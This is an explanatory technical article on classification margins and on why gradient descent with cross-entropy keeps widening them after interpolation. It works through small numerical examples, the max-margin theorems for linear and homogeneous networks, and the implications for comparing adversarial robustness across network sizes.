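# Margin growth after interpolation and robustness comparisons across model sizes

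## What is a classification margin, and why might training length affect it?

A classifier assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its margin on an input measures how far that input is from getting a different label. Researchers use "margin" for several quantities, some of which are differences between the numbers a model outputs, while others are distances between inputs. When the margin is a distance between inputs, a large margin means that small changes to the input cannot change the label. A large difference between outputs does not guarantee this by itself, and it can keep growing long after the model labels all its training data correctly.

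### Scores, softmax and cross-entropy

A neural network classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* introduces the idea with pictures of cats, chickens and dogs. For a smaller example with the same classes, suppose that two numbers, x₁ and x₂, describe each picture, and that a model computes the score 3x₁ for cat, 4x₂ for chicken and always 0 for dog. A picture of a cat with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.25 gets the scores 3, 1 and 0, so the model correctly predicts cat.

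The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Here the three powers are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.84 for cat, 0.11 for chicken and 0.04 for dog. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. For this picture, the loss is −ln 0.84, or about 0.17. It would be zero only if the probability of cat were exactly 1, which no finite scores can produce.

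Training lowers the average loss over the training data by repeatedly making small adjustments to the model's parameters, or weights. Each adjustment uses one batch, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines as the set of examples in one training iteration. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so an epoch with batches of 256 takes about 235 adjustments.

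Suppose we add two more training pictures, a chicken at (0, 1) and a dog at (−1, −1). The chicken's scores are 0, 4 and 0, and the dog's are −3, −4 and 0, so the model labels all three training pictures correctly. Labeling every training example correctly is called interpolation, and labeling almost all of them correctly, for instance 99%, is called near-interpolation. Training data are separable for a given type of model if some setting of its parameters classifies them all correctly, as the weights 3 and 4 do here.

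The loss stays above zero after interpolation, as Lyu and Li (2019) point out in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*. The average loss on the three pictures is 0.091. If both weights double, every score doubles and the average loss falls to 0.008, but the predictions stay the same. More generally, Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that for linear models on separable data, the loss is positive for all finite weights but tends to zero as the weights grow in a direction that separates the classes. Accuracy depends only on which score is highest, but cross-entropy also depends on how far that score exceeds the others, so training can keep reducing the loss after accuracy reaches 100%.

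### Margins in the scores

The logit margin of an example is the score of its correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. For the cat, chicken and dog pictures it is 2, 4 and 3. A wrong prediction gives a negative logit margin. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) uses the predicted class in place of the correct one, so its margin is never negative.

Doubling the weights in the example doubles the logit margins to 4, 8 and 6 without improving the classifier's decisions. Logit margins are therefore hard to compare between models, since one model may have larger weights.

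The normalised margin removes the effect of overall scale. It applies most naturally to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. Deep networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, are homogeneous if they have no bias terms (constants added to a layer's sums). The power is then the number of layers, so doubling all the weights of a three-layer network multiplies its scores by 2³ = 8. Lyu and Li divide the smallest logit margin on the training set by the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) raised to that same power.

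In the example, the norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5, the power is 1 and the smallest logit margin is 2, so the normalised margin is 2/5 = 0.4. Doubling the weights makes it 4/10, which is still 0.4. Training can raise the normalised margin only by changing the direction of the weights, meaning their proportions to one another.

### Distance in the input space

The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point that the model classifies differently. Distance here means straight-line distance, although researchers also use other norms. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) warns that margins in the output and input spaces are "very different" despite the shared name.

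Doubling all the scores does not change any input margin. The highest score stays the highest for every input, so the boundaries between the classes do not move.

| Picture | Logit margin | Logit margin, scores doubled | Loss | Loss, scores doubled | Input margin, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (1, 0.25) | 2 | 4 | 0.170 | 0.021 | 0.4 |
| Chicken (0, 1) | 4 | 8 | 0.036 | 0.001 | 0.8 |
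| Dog (−1, −1) | 3 | 6 | 0.066 | 0.003 | 1.0 |

The two kinds of margin are nevertheless connected, through the Lipschitz constant: the largest rate at which a function's output can change as its input moves. Write m for the logit margin of a correctly classified input x, and D for the score of the correct class minus the score of some rival class. Let B be a Lipschitz constant that holds for D whichever rival it is. If the input moves by a step δ of length ‖δ‖, then

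D(x + δ) ≥ D(x) − B‖δ‖ ≥ m − B‖δ‖,

and m − B‖δ‖ is above zero for every step shorter than m/B.

No other class can score higher than the correct class within a distance m/B of the input, so the input margin is at least m/B. Doubling the scores doubles both m and B, so this lower bound doesn't change.

The guarantee is exact for a linear classifier because the difference between two scores changes at the full rate B all along the shortest straight line to the boundary. In the example, the cat score minus the chicken score is 3x₁ − 4x₂, which has Lipschitz constant 5, so the cat's input margin is 2/5 = 0.4. The cat and chicken scores tie at 2.28 at the point (0.76, 0.57), which is exactly 0.4 from the cat.

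With more than two classes, the exact result requires a separate constant for each rival class. The dog picture leads cat by 3 and chicken by 4, and the constants for those two differences are also 3 and 4, so both boundaries are at distance 1. Dividing the logit margin of 3 by the larger constant would guarantee only 0.75. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses a constant for each pair of classes and treats a single constant for the whole network as a cruder alternative. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that if L is the constant for the whole list of scores, the guarantee becomes m/(√2 L). In the example, L is 4, and the guarantee for the cat drops from 0.4 to 0.35.

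For deep networks, the bound can be far below the true distance. B is a worst-case rate over all inputs, and the scores near a particular image may change much more slowly. B is also usually estimated by multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants together, which takes little computation but typically gives a value that is much too high. Still, no formula that uses only the logit margin and the Lipschitz constant can guarantee a larger distance in general. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proves this by constructing a function whose top two scores tie at exactly the guaranteed distance.

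A logit margin can mean little without B. Brau and colleagues plot the logit margin of a ResNet-56, a standard image network with 56 layers, on one image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The margin starts at 10.2 and falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A second network, built so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, has a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

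Elsayed and colleagues approximate the margin locally, without a guarantee. They divide the difference between two class scores by the length of its gradient at the input, which is how fast the difference can change there. The result is exact for linear classifiers but only an estimate for deep networks, because a deep network's gradient can change between the input and the boundary.

### Minimum or average, training set or test set

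Each data point has its own margin, and researchers summarise these margins in different ways. In the example, the smallest input margin is 0.4 and the average is 0.73. The average can grow while the minimum stays the same, because a single ambiguous training image can keep the minimum low even as training moves the model's boundaries away from nearly all the other images.

Lyu and Li prove their results about the minimum, measured in scores and on the training set. The main quantity in von Berg and colleagues is class stability, the average input margin over the data distribution, which they estimate on test images. A proof that the first quantity grows does not settle what happens to the second. There are two gaps to cross, from scores to distances and from the worst training example to a typical new input. The Lipschitz bound helps with the first gap. If one averages both sides of it,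 class stability is at least the average logit margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, a ratio that von Berg and colleagues call normalised co-stability. (The normalised margin is a different ratio, with a power of the weight norm underneath.)

Class stability also includes test images that the model misclassifies, since it measures the distance to a change of prediction whether or not the prediction was right. A model's class stability can therefore increase because its wrong predictions become harder to change.

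### Robust accuracy and attacks

Robust accuracy at radius ε is the fraction of inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change of size at most ε. At radius 0 it is ordinary accuracy. In the example it is 100% at radius 0.3, two thirds at 0.5 and one third at 0.9.

Robust accuracy falls as the radius grows. For a model without errors, the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius equals the average input margin. Robust accuracy at a single radius is a poorer summary, because the curves of two models can cross. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Frontiers* that this happens often. When they moved away from a popular benchmark's standard radius, 17 defended CIFAR-10 models shifted by at least five places in the ranking.

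Computing exact input margins is infeasible for deep networks of practical size, because deciding whether any change within a given radius alters the prediction is NP-complete for common ReLU networks. Researchers usually estimate the margin with attacks, which are algorithms that search near an input for a point the network labels differently. If an attack finds such a point at distance 0.5, the input margin is at most 0.5, but it may be smaller because the search could have missed a nearer point. Attacks therefore give an upper bound on the input margin, while the Lipschitz bound gives a lower one.

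The same caution applies to robust accuracy, which looks too high when the attack is weak. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) uses AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, but still describes the resulting accuracy as an upper bound because someone may discover a stronger attack.

Limits on the search can instead make the estimate too low. von Berg and colleagues ran several attacks up to a radius of 2.0 and kept the smallest successful change for each image. When every attack on an image failed, they recorded 2.0, even though the true distance may be larger. These failures occurred mainly in their largest networks, so the cap could hide part of any advantage that larger networks have.

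### Two causes in one comparison

Suppose that a researcher wants to know whether larger networks have larger margins, and trains each network until it reaches 99% training accuracy. This stopping rule gives the networks about the same fit but different amounts of training. In the MNIST experiments of von Berg and colleagues, narrow networks needed up to seven epochs to reach 99%, and the widest needed two. Some margins keep growing as training with cross-entropy continues. In the linear case, this training turns the weights towards the max-margin direction, which has the largest possible normalised margin. The extra epochs may therefore account for part of the narrow networks' margins, so a difference in margin between a narrow and a wide network can come from size, training length, or both.

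## Why does cross-entropy keep changing a model that already fits its data?

Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, lowers a loss by moving the weights a short way along the negative of the gradient, the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The length of each move is the length of the gradient times the step size, or learning rate, so the weights stop moving only where the gradient is zero. With cross-entropy and separable data, the gradient is not zero at any finite weights, so the weights keep changing after interpolation.

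### The pull of a correct example

Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct class of a training example. A gradient step on that example raises the correct score with a strength of 1 − p, which we can call the example's pull, and lowers the rival scores with strengths that add up to the same amount. The cat picture from the previous section has p = 0.84, so its pull is 0.16 even though the prediction is right. Doubling the scores reduces the pull to 0.02, but no finite scores reduce either the pull or the loss to zero.

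On separable data, the pulls of different examples don't cancel one another. A linear model with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, shows why. The model predicts the sign of w·x, where w is the weights and x is the input. If z is the input multiplied by its label, then w·z is positive exactly when the prediction is correct, and it serves as the logit margin m. Cross-entropy becomes the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where log is the natural logarithm, and the pull is 1/(1 + e^m). Each step adds to w a sum of the points z, each multiplied by its pull and the step size.

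If the data are separable, some weight vector w* has w*·z > 0 for every training point. Each point's term in the gradient sum then moves w further along w*, so the sum cannot be zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) use this argument in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* to show that no finite weights minimise the loss. They also show that gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the gradient towards zero, which requires every logit margin, and therefore the weights, to grow without limit.

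Adding a penalty on the squared length of the weights gives the loss a finite minimiser, where training can settle. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (2025) studies this case.

### Losses that can stop

Two other common losses allow training to finish without a penalty. An example uses the label-signed points z₁ = (0, 1) and z₂ = (4, 2), with weights starting at zero.

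The squared loss, (m − 1)², is zero when the margin m is exactly 1, and it penalizes larger margins as well as smaller ones. Both points have a margin of 1 at w = (−0.25, 1), and gradient descent with a small step size converges there. When many weight vectors fit the targets exactly, gradient descent on a linear model converges to the one closest to the starting weights, as Vardi explains.

The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is zero for every margin m of at least 1. With a step size of 0.1 on the summed loss, gradient descent reaches w = (0.4, 1) after eight steps and stops there, because the margins are 1 and 3.6. If it started from (1, 1), where the margins are 1 and 6, it would never move. The final weights therefore depend on the starting weights. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019) note in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that training with the hinge loss generally misses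 the max-margin direction for this reason.

### The logistic loss on the same two points

The max-margin direction for these points is (0, 1), which gives them normalised margins of 1 and 2. No direction gives a larger smallest margin, because z₁ has length 1 and its normalised margin cannot exceed its length.

At zero weights, both points have probability 1/2 and equal pulls, so the first step moves w along z₁ + z₂ = (4, 3), or direction (0.8, 0.6). This step puts both points on the correct side, so the model now interpolates the data. The points' normalised margins are 0.6 and 4.4.

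From then on the pulls are unequal. With a step size of 0.1 on the summed loss, they are 0.46 for z₁ and 0.25 for z₂ after the first step, and 0.34 and 0.03 after ten steps. The updates consist more and more of z₁, which points along (0, 1), so the weights turn toward that direction.

| Steps | Summed loss | Smallest normalised margin | Gap to the maximum of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
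| 10 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.097 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 0.0010 | 0.994 | 0.006 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The first weight levels off at about 0.73, while the second eventually grows by about 2.3 with each tenfold increase in the number of steps. The early contribution of z₂ remains but becomes small relative to the rest.

In a two-class linear model like this one, the smallest normalised margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. After interpolation, that distance grows from 0.6 to nearly 1.

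### The max-margin theorem

Soudry and colleagues proved that this happens on all linearly separable data. Their theorem assumes a linear model without a constant term, a smooth loss that decreases to zero with an exponential tail (its slope behaves like e^(−m) for large margins), and a fixed step size small enough for the loss to fall steadily. The starting weights can be anything. The weights after t steps are then

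w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training point a logit margin of at least 1. For almost all datasets, the residual ρ(t) stays bounded. The first term grows without limit, so the direction of w(t) converges to the direction of ŵ.

Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the max-margin direction, even though the loss has no explicit margin term or limit on the weights. If a weight vector gives a smallest margin of 1, its normalised margin is 1 divided by its length, so the shortest such vector has the largest normalised margin. That vector is also the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, an older method that explicitly searches for the widest separation.

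In the two-point example, ŵ is (0, 1) and the residual approaches about (0.73, −2.3).

"Almost all" excludes datasets whose geometry contains an exact coincidence, which has probability zero if the inputs come from a continuous distribution. Even for the excluded datasets, the residual grows no faster than log log t, so the direction still converges.

The missing constant term matters slightly more in practice. The theorem still applies if one adds a constant b by appending a 1 to every input, but the limit then minimises ‖w‖² + b². The standard support vector machine minimises only ‖w‖², so the two boundaries can differ.

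### Why the closest points decide the direction

The argument is easiest to follow if we assume that the direction of the weights converges to some unit vector u. The full proof doesn't need this assumption.

1. Every logit margin grows without limit, so the pull of each point is eventually close to e^(−m).

2. Write g for the length of the weights. A point with normalised margin u·z has a logit margin of about g(u·z), and its pull is roughly e^(−g(u·z)). If another point's normalised margin is larger by δ, its pull is smaller by a factor of about e^(−gδ), which tends to zero as g grows. Only the points with the smallest margin, called the support vectors, keep a noticeable share of the update.

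3. Each late update is therefore a sum of support vectors with positive coefficients. Because the weights grow without limit, the early updates and the starting weights become negligible in proportion, and u itself must be a sum of support vectors with coefficients that are positive or zero.

4. Rescale u so that the smallest margin is 1. The result is a sum of training points in which only points with margin exactly 1 have positive coefficients. These are the optimality conditions of the support vector machine (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions). For this problem, any vector that meets them is the solution.

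In the two-point example, the direction (0, 1) meets the conditions because it equals 1·z₁ + 0·z₂, and z₂, whose coefficient is zero, has the larger margin. The first step's direction, rescaled to a smallest margin of 1, is (1.33, 1), or one third of z₁ plus one third of z₂. This violates the conditions because z₂ has a margin of 7.33 there and should have a coefficient of zero, so training must eventually move away from this direction.

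The same reasoning explains why the weights grow logarithmically. If w = ŵ log t, a support vector has a logit margin of log t and a pull of e^(−log t) = 1/t. Each step then adds an amount proportional to 1/t to the weights, and the sum of these amounts grows like log t.

### More than two classes

Softmax cross-entropy with several classes behaves in the same way. The model has one weight vector w_k for each class k, and Soudry and colleagues prove that, for almost all separable datasets and a small enough step size, each one follows w_k(t) = ŵ_k log t plus a bounded residual. The vectors ŵ_k have the smallest possible sum of squared lengths among those that satisfy

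ŵ_y·x ≥ ŵ_k·x + 1

for every training input x with correct class y and every other class k. In words, the correct score must beat each rival by at least 1. Among the solutions that achieve this, gradient descent heads for the one with the smallest weights.

### How slowly the margin approaches its maximum

According to Soudry and colleagues, the training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while the gap between the smallest normalised margin and its maximum shrinks much more slowly, in proportion to 1/log t.

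Suppose the gap after t steps is C/log t for some constant C. Halving it requires doubling log t, which means squaring the number of steps, because 2 log t = log t². A model that has trained for 2,000 steps would have to reach 4,000,000 steps to halve its gap, but only 4,000 to halve its loss. Halving the gap again would take 16 trillion steps. If the loss is 10⁻⁴, it has to fall to roughly 10⁻⁸ for the gap to halve.

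The 1/log t rate comes from the constants in the residual. When there are several support vectors, their logit margins usually equal log t plus different constants. Dividing by the length of the weights, which also grows like log t, leaves differences of order 1/log t in the normalised margins. The two-point example has only one support vector, so this term cancels and the gap shrinks faster, as 1/log² t.

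A few extra epochs may still matter. The 1/log t rate describes the late stage of training, and in the two-point example the margin rises far more in the first 100 steps than in the next million. Vardi also describes a proof by Ohad Shamir that gradient descent reaches a sufficiently large margin on a sufficiently large part of the training set much sooner than it approaches the max-margin direction.

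The late-stage formula would predict a modest effect for the MNIST networks of von Berg and colleagues. With batches of 256, two epochs are about 470 steps and seven are about 1,645, so a gap of C/log t would be 17% smaller after seven epochs than after two. But these networks were nonlinear and had only just reached 99% accuracy, and the formula covers neither condition.

### An image network trained for 4,000 epochs

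Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation, using a constant learning rate and momentum (which adds part of the previous step to the next one). The weight norm in the table is that of the last layer, and the validation figures come from images the network did not train on.

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
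|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The weights keep growing, but more and more slowly, as the linear theory would suggest. The training loss falls faster than 1/t, dropping by a factor of more than 3,000 while the number of epochs grows by a factor of 80.

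The validation loss more than doubles even as the validation error falls from 12.4% to 8.9%. This can happen because growing weights make the network more confident in its mistakes as well as its correct answers. For a misclassified image, the logistic loss is roughly the size of the negative logit margin. Doubling all the scores therefore roughly doubles the loss on a badly misclassified image, while the loss on correctly classified images is already small and has little room to fall.

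Suppose a two-class model gets 12 of 100 validation images wrong, and every logit margin is 2 or −2. Its average loss is 0.37. After more training it gets only 9 wrong, but the margins are now 5 or −5, and the average loss rises to 0.46.

For linear models, Soudry and colleagues prove that if the max-margin classifier gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss must eventually grow at least as fast as log t. They therefore recommend watching the validation error when deciding whether to stop training. Using validation loss to pick from the six epochs in the table would mean stopping at epoch 50, which has the highest validation error.

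The table is weaker evidence that training after interpolation helps. Most of the improvement comes by epoch 400, when the network still misclassifies 0.07% of its training images. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, with training error at zero, validation error falls by just 0.02 percentage points. A growing margin could explain the lower error, but the experiment does not test this because the table contains no margins.

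### Other loss functions

The second step of the argument depends on the exponential tail of the loss. Nacson and colleagues studied losses whose gradients shrink at other rates as the margin grows.

If the pull shrinks faster than any inverse power of the margin, gradient descent on a linear model still converges to the max-margin direction, provided the directions of the weights and the gradient converge. If the pull shrinks only polynomially, gradient descent may not converge to the max-margin direction. Suppose the pull is 1/m², where m is the margin. A point with twice the margin of another then always has a quarter of its pull, however large the weights become, so it keeps affecting the updates. In the two-point example, the weights would settle near the direction (0.30, 0.95), and the smallest normalised margin would stop at 0.95.

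The tail also affects the speed of convergence. Nacson and colleagues prove that, with a fixed step size, no tail in the broad family of losses they study gives a better rate than the exponential tail's 1/log t. A tail of e^(−m²), for instance, guarantees only 1/√(log t), so halving the gap could require raising the number of steps to the fourth power. They say they have no intuitive explanation for why the exponential tail is best.

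### Larger steps

Much of the slowness comes from the shrinking gradient, which makes the updates tiny when the step size is fixed. Nacson and colleagues divided each gradient by the current loss and used a step size that falls as 1/√t. For the exponential loss e^(−m), they prove that the gap then shrinks at least as fast as log t/√t. If the gap followed that formula exactly, halving it from step 2,000 would take until about step 12,300 instead of step 4,000,000.

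A similar method, which divides by the length of the gradient, lowered test error on neural networks compared with ordinary gradient descent. On MNIST, a network with 5,000 hidden units reached 1.4% instead of 1.91%, both after 3,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, a 28-layer network reached 6.93% instead of 9.90%, though standard training in small batches with momentum and a weight penalty did better still, at 4.45%. The lower test errors show that the steps were more productive, but not that the margins were larger.

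Another way to speed up training is to use a very large constant step size η. In *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) analysed steps so large that the loss at first goes up and down. They proved that on separable data this phase lasts at most on the order of η steps. The loss then falls steadily, to about 1/(ηt) at step t. A run of T steps can therefore use a step size proportional to T and finish with a loss of about 1/T², ignoring logarithmic factors. On some datasets, if the step size is constant and the loss never rises, the final loss is at least of order 1/T.

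The loss falls faster, but there is no matching guarantee for the margin. With a fixed step size, the direction of the weights still converges to the max-margin direction if training continues indefinitely. Wu and colleagues could not prove that the final margin is good when the step size grows with the budget, because the norm of the weights may then be as large as the step size.

The two-point example shows that a lower loss can go with a smaller normalised margin when the step sizes differ. With a step size of 1,000, the first step takes the weights from zero to (2000, 1500). The logit margins are then 1,500 and 11,000, so the loss is about e^(−1500), which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The weights point in the direction (0.8, 0.6), which gives a smallest normalised margin of 0.6, and the remaining gradient is far too small to turn them in any feasible number of steps. With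 a step size of 0.1, the loss after 100 steps is still 0.097, but the smallest normalised margin is already 0.96.

In *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026), Crawshaw and Liu proved that for two-dimensional data with a given number of points and a given margin, the length of the unstable phase has a limit that does not depend on the step size η. They conjectured that the same holds in higher dimensions, but *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) disproved this. With n points in d dimensions and a small enough margin, the longest possible unstable phase grows as log η to the power min(n − 2, d − 2). In the paper's simulation with three points in three dimensions, the loss kept oscillating after the model had classified every point correctly, so even a linear model's loss can rise for a while after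 interpolation.

Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, used a different proof to show that with a step size of 1/ε, the number of steps needed to bring the loss down to ε grows only as a power of log(1/ε). *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that oscillation isn't necessary for speed, since a simple schedule of increasing step sizes avoids the unstable phase and still makes the loss fall exponentially. All these rates describe how fast the loss falls.

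This freedom depends on separable data. If no weights classify every example correctly, the logistic loss normally has a finite minimiser, and *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) explains that steps above a critical size make that minimiser unstable.

### When it is better to stop early

A larger margin on the training set is not always useful. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied noisy data in which the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution and the labels are drawn at random from a logistic model, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes. Because the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, the training data are separable despite the noise, and gradient descent converges to the max-margin direction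 for the noisy labels.

If training stops at a well-chosen time, the model's predicted probabilities and error rate both approach the best possible as the training set grows. If training continues indefinitely, the model's confidence keeps growing, so the expected loss on new data goes to infinity and the predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a fixed amount. The same growth in confidence raised the validation loss on CIFAR-10.

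In this setting, classification accuracy can suffer too. For a broad class of these problems, Wu and colleagues prove that every classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error of at least order 1/√(log n), where n is the number of training examples. Halving that bound requires raising n to the fourth power. A model stopped early can reach a small excess error with a number of examples only polynomial in the accuracy required. The lower bound applies to every classifier that fits the noise, including the max-margin classifier, so widening the margin cannot bring the error below it.

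This does not contradict the falling validation error on CIFAR-10, since the proof relies on substantial label noise. The proof also doesn't give a practical rule for when to stop training, because the stopping time it uses depends on the true weights, which nobody knows in practice.

Wu and colleagues also compare early stopping with a weight penalty. They match training for t steps of size η to a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 1/(ηt). For every smooth convex loss and every stopping time, gradient descent with a small step size from zero weights gives a weight vector within 45 degrees of the solution with the matching penalty, and the lengths of the two vectors differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. So for linear models, training one model for seven epochs and another for two at the same step size is roughly like giving the second a penalty three and a half times as strong.

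## Does the margin also grow in deep networks trained with modern optimisers?

In deep homogeneous networks trained by gradient descent, the margin grows once the training loss is small enough. Lyu and Li proved that a quantity closely related to the normalised margin never decreases after that point. Most networks in use violate at least one assumption of that proof. They have bias terms, residual connections or normalisation layers, they are trained with weight decay and limited numerical precision, and their optimiser usually rescales the gradient before each step, as Adam and Muon do. Later work extends the result to some of these cases, but not to the combination of Adam, Muon and batch normalisation that von Berg and colleagues used in their MNIST networks.

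### The smoothed margin

Multiplying all the weights of a homogeneous network by a positive constant c multiplies its scores by c^L, where L is the number of layers if the units are ReLUs. Homogeneous networks can have convolutional layers, as Vardi explains, but not residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) or bias terms after the first hidden layer. For example, f(x) = abx has two layers with one weight each, and doubling both weights quadruples the output, so L = 2.

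Lyu and Li mainly studied gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write mᵢ for the logit margin of training example i, ρ for the norm of the weights and J for the total loss over the training set. With the exponential loss, J is the sum of the terms e^(−mᵢ). The smoothed normalised margin is

γ = log(1/J) / ρ^L.

The ordinary normalised margin uses the smallest mᵢ as its numerator instead of log(1/J). With N training examples, the two numerators differ by at most log N, which is 11 for MNIST, so the difference matters less as the margins grow.

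Once J falls below 1, γ never decreases, and it strictly increases whenever the direction of the weights changes. The loss then tends to zero and the weights grow without limit. The ordinary normalised margin may dip briefly, but the gap between it and γ shrinks to zero.

With exponential loss, a total loss below 1 guarantees interpolation, because every misclassified example adds at least 1. With cross-entropy, each adds at least ln 2, so the threshold is a total loss of ln 2. On MNIST's 60,000 training images, this is an average loss of about 0.000012. A network with 99% training accuracy still misclassifies 600 images, so its total loss is at least 600 times the threshold. Von Berg and colleagues stopped training at 99%, so the theorem would not yet apply to their networks even if they were homogeneous.

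### Why the smoothed margin cannot fall

Let θ be the weights, u their direction, and v their velocity. Under gradient flow, v is the negative gradient of J, so J falls at the rate ‖v‖². A prime denotes a time derivative.

1. *Euler's identity.* Multiplying the weights by c multiplies each margin by c^L. Differentiating this with respect to c, at c = 1, gives θ·∇mᵢ = L mᵢ. The velocity is the sum of the terms e^(−mᵢ)∇mᵢ, so θ·v is L times the sum of the terms e^(−mᵢ)mᵢ. Every mᵢ is at least log(1/J), and therefore θ·v ≥ L J log(1/J). Since θ·v equals ρρ′, the weights must be growing whenever J is below 1.

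2. *Radial and tangential motion.* The velocity has a part that lengthens the weights, with speed ρ′, and a part at right angles to it that turns them, with speed ρ‖u′‖. By Pythagoras, ‖v‖² = ρ′² + ρ²‖u′‖².

3. *The final inequality.* The relative growth rate of γ is the growth rate of log(1/J) minus L times the growth rate of ρ:

γ′/γ = ‖v‖² / (J log(1/J)) − Lρ′/ρ.

Euler's identity showed that J log(1/J) is at most ρρ′/L. Putting that bound and the Pythagorean sum into the fraction gives

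γ′/γ ≥ L(ρ′² + ρ²‖u′‖²)/(ρρ′) − Lρ′/ρ = Lρ‖u′‖²/ρ′ ≥ 0.

The radial terms cancel, so only changes in the direction of the weights affect the normalised margin. Training can lower the loss a great deal by increasing the norm of the weights, but this does not guarantee that the normalised margin grows.

Suppose the network f(x) = abx is trained on a single example, x = 1 with a positive label, and training has reached a = 2 and b = 1. The logit margin is 2, the loss is e^(−2) = 0.14, and the normalised margin is 2/(2² + 1²) = 0.4. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² fixed at 3, so a and b get closer together as they grow. When b reaches 3, a is 3.46 and the normalised margin is 0.495, close to its maximum of 0.5. The boundary stays at x = 0, so the input margin stays at 1.

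### How fast the loss and the weights change

After training time t, the loss is of order 1/(t (log t)^(2−2/L)) and the weight norm is of order (log t)^(1/L). Setting L = 1 gives the rates for linear models, 1/t and log t. In a four-layer network, squaring the training time increases the weight norm by only about 19% but doubles the logit margins, which scale with the fourth power of the norm.

Lyu and Li proved the same rates for ordinary gradient descent, with t replaced by the sum of the learning rates. The gradient descent result requires a smooth network. ReLU networks have kinks, so only the gradient-flow result covers them.

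### What the weights converge to

The weights of a linear model converge to the max-margin direction. For deep networks, Lyu and Li proved the weaker result that any direction the weights approach in the limit satisfies the KKT conditions of the max-margin problem. As in the linear case, this problem is to find the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a logit margin of at least 1. The KKT conditions also have the same form, with the gradients of the training margins in place of the training points.

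For a linear model, any solution that satisfies the KKT conditions is optimal. For a deep network, the conditions are necessary but, as Vardi explains, not sufficient even for a local optimum. A KKT point is like a point where a function's gradient is zero, which need not be a minimum.

If the small network has a second path, training can converge to the worse of two solutions that both satisfy the KKT conditions. Let f(x) = abx₁ + cdx₂, with one training input, (1, 2), whose label is positive. The logit margin is ab + 2cd. The weights a = b = 1 and c = d = 0 satisfy the KKT conditions with a normalised margin of 1/2, and the boundary lies at distance 1 from the training input. The weights a = b = 0 and c = d = 0.71 also satisfy them, with a normalised margin of 1 and a distance of 2. Training that starts with c = d = 0 never reaches the better solution, because the gradient of c is proportional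 to d and vice versa, so both stay at zero. In this example, any small positive starting values for c and d would eventually move training away from the worse solution, but no general theorem rules out convergence to poor solutions in larger networks.

The direction does not always converge. Lyu and Li constructed a smooth homogeneous function for which it circles forever. According to Vardi, Ji and Telgarsky later proved that the direction converges under gradient flow for homogeneous networks. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* that this proof needs a regularity condition, which nearly all practical networks meet.

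### Margin curves on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network with four weight layers on MNIST, using batches of 100 and no momentum. At a constant learning rate of 0.01, the network fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. The normalised margin kept rising slowly after that, reaching about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs.

They then set the learning rate to a factor divided by the current training loss. They raised the factor by 15% after each epoch in which the loss fell. If the loss rose, they lowered the factor and repeated the epoch. The network now fitted the data after about 20 epochs, and its margin grew much faster.

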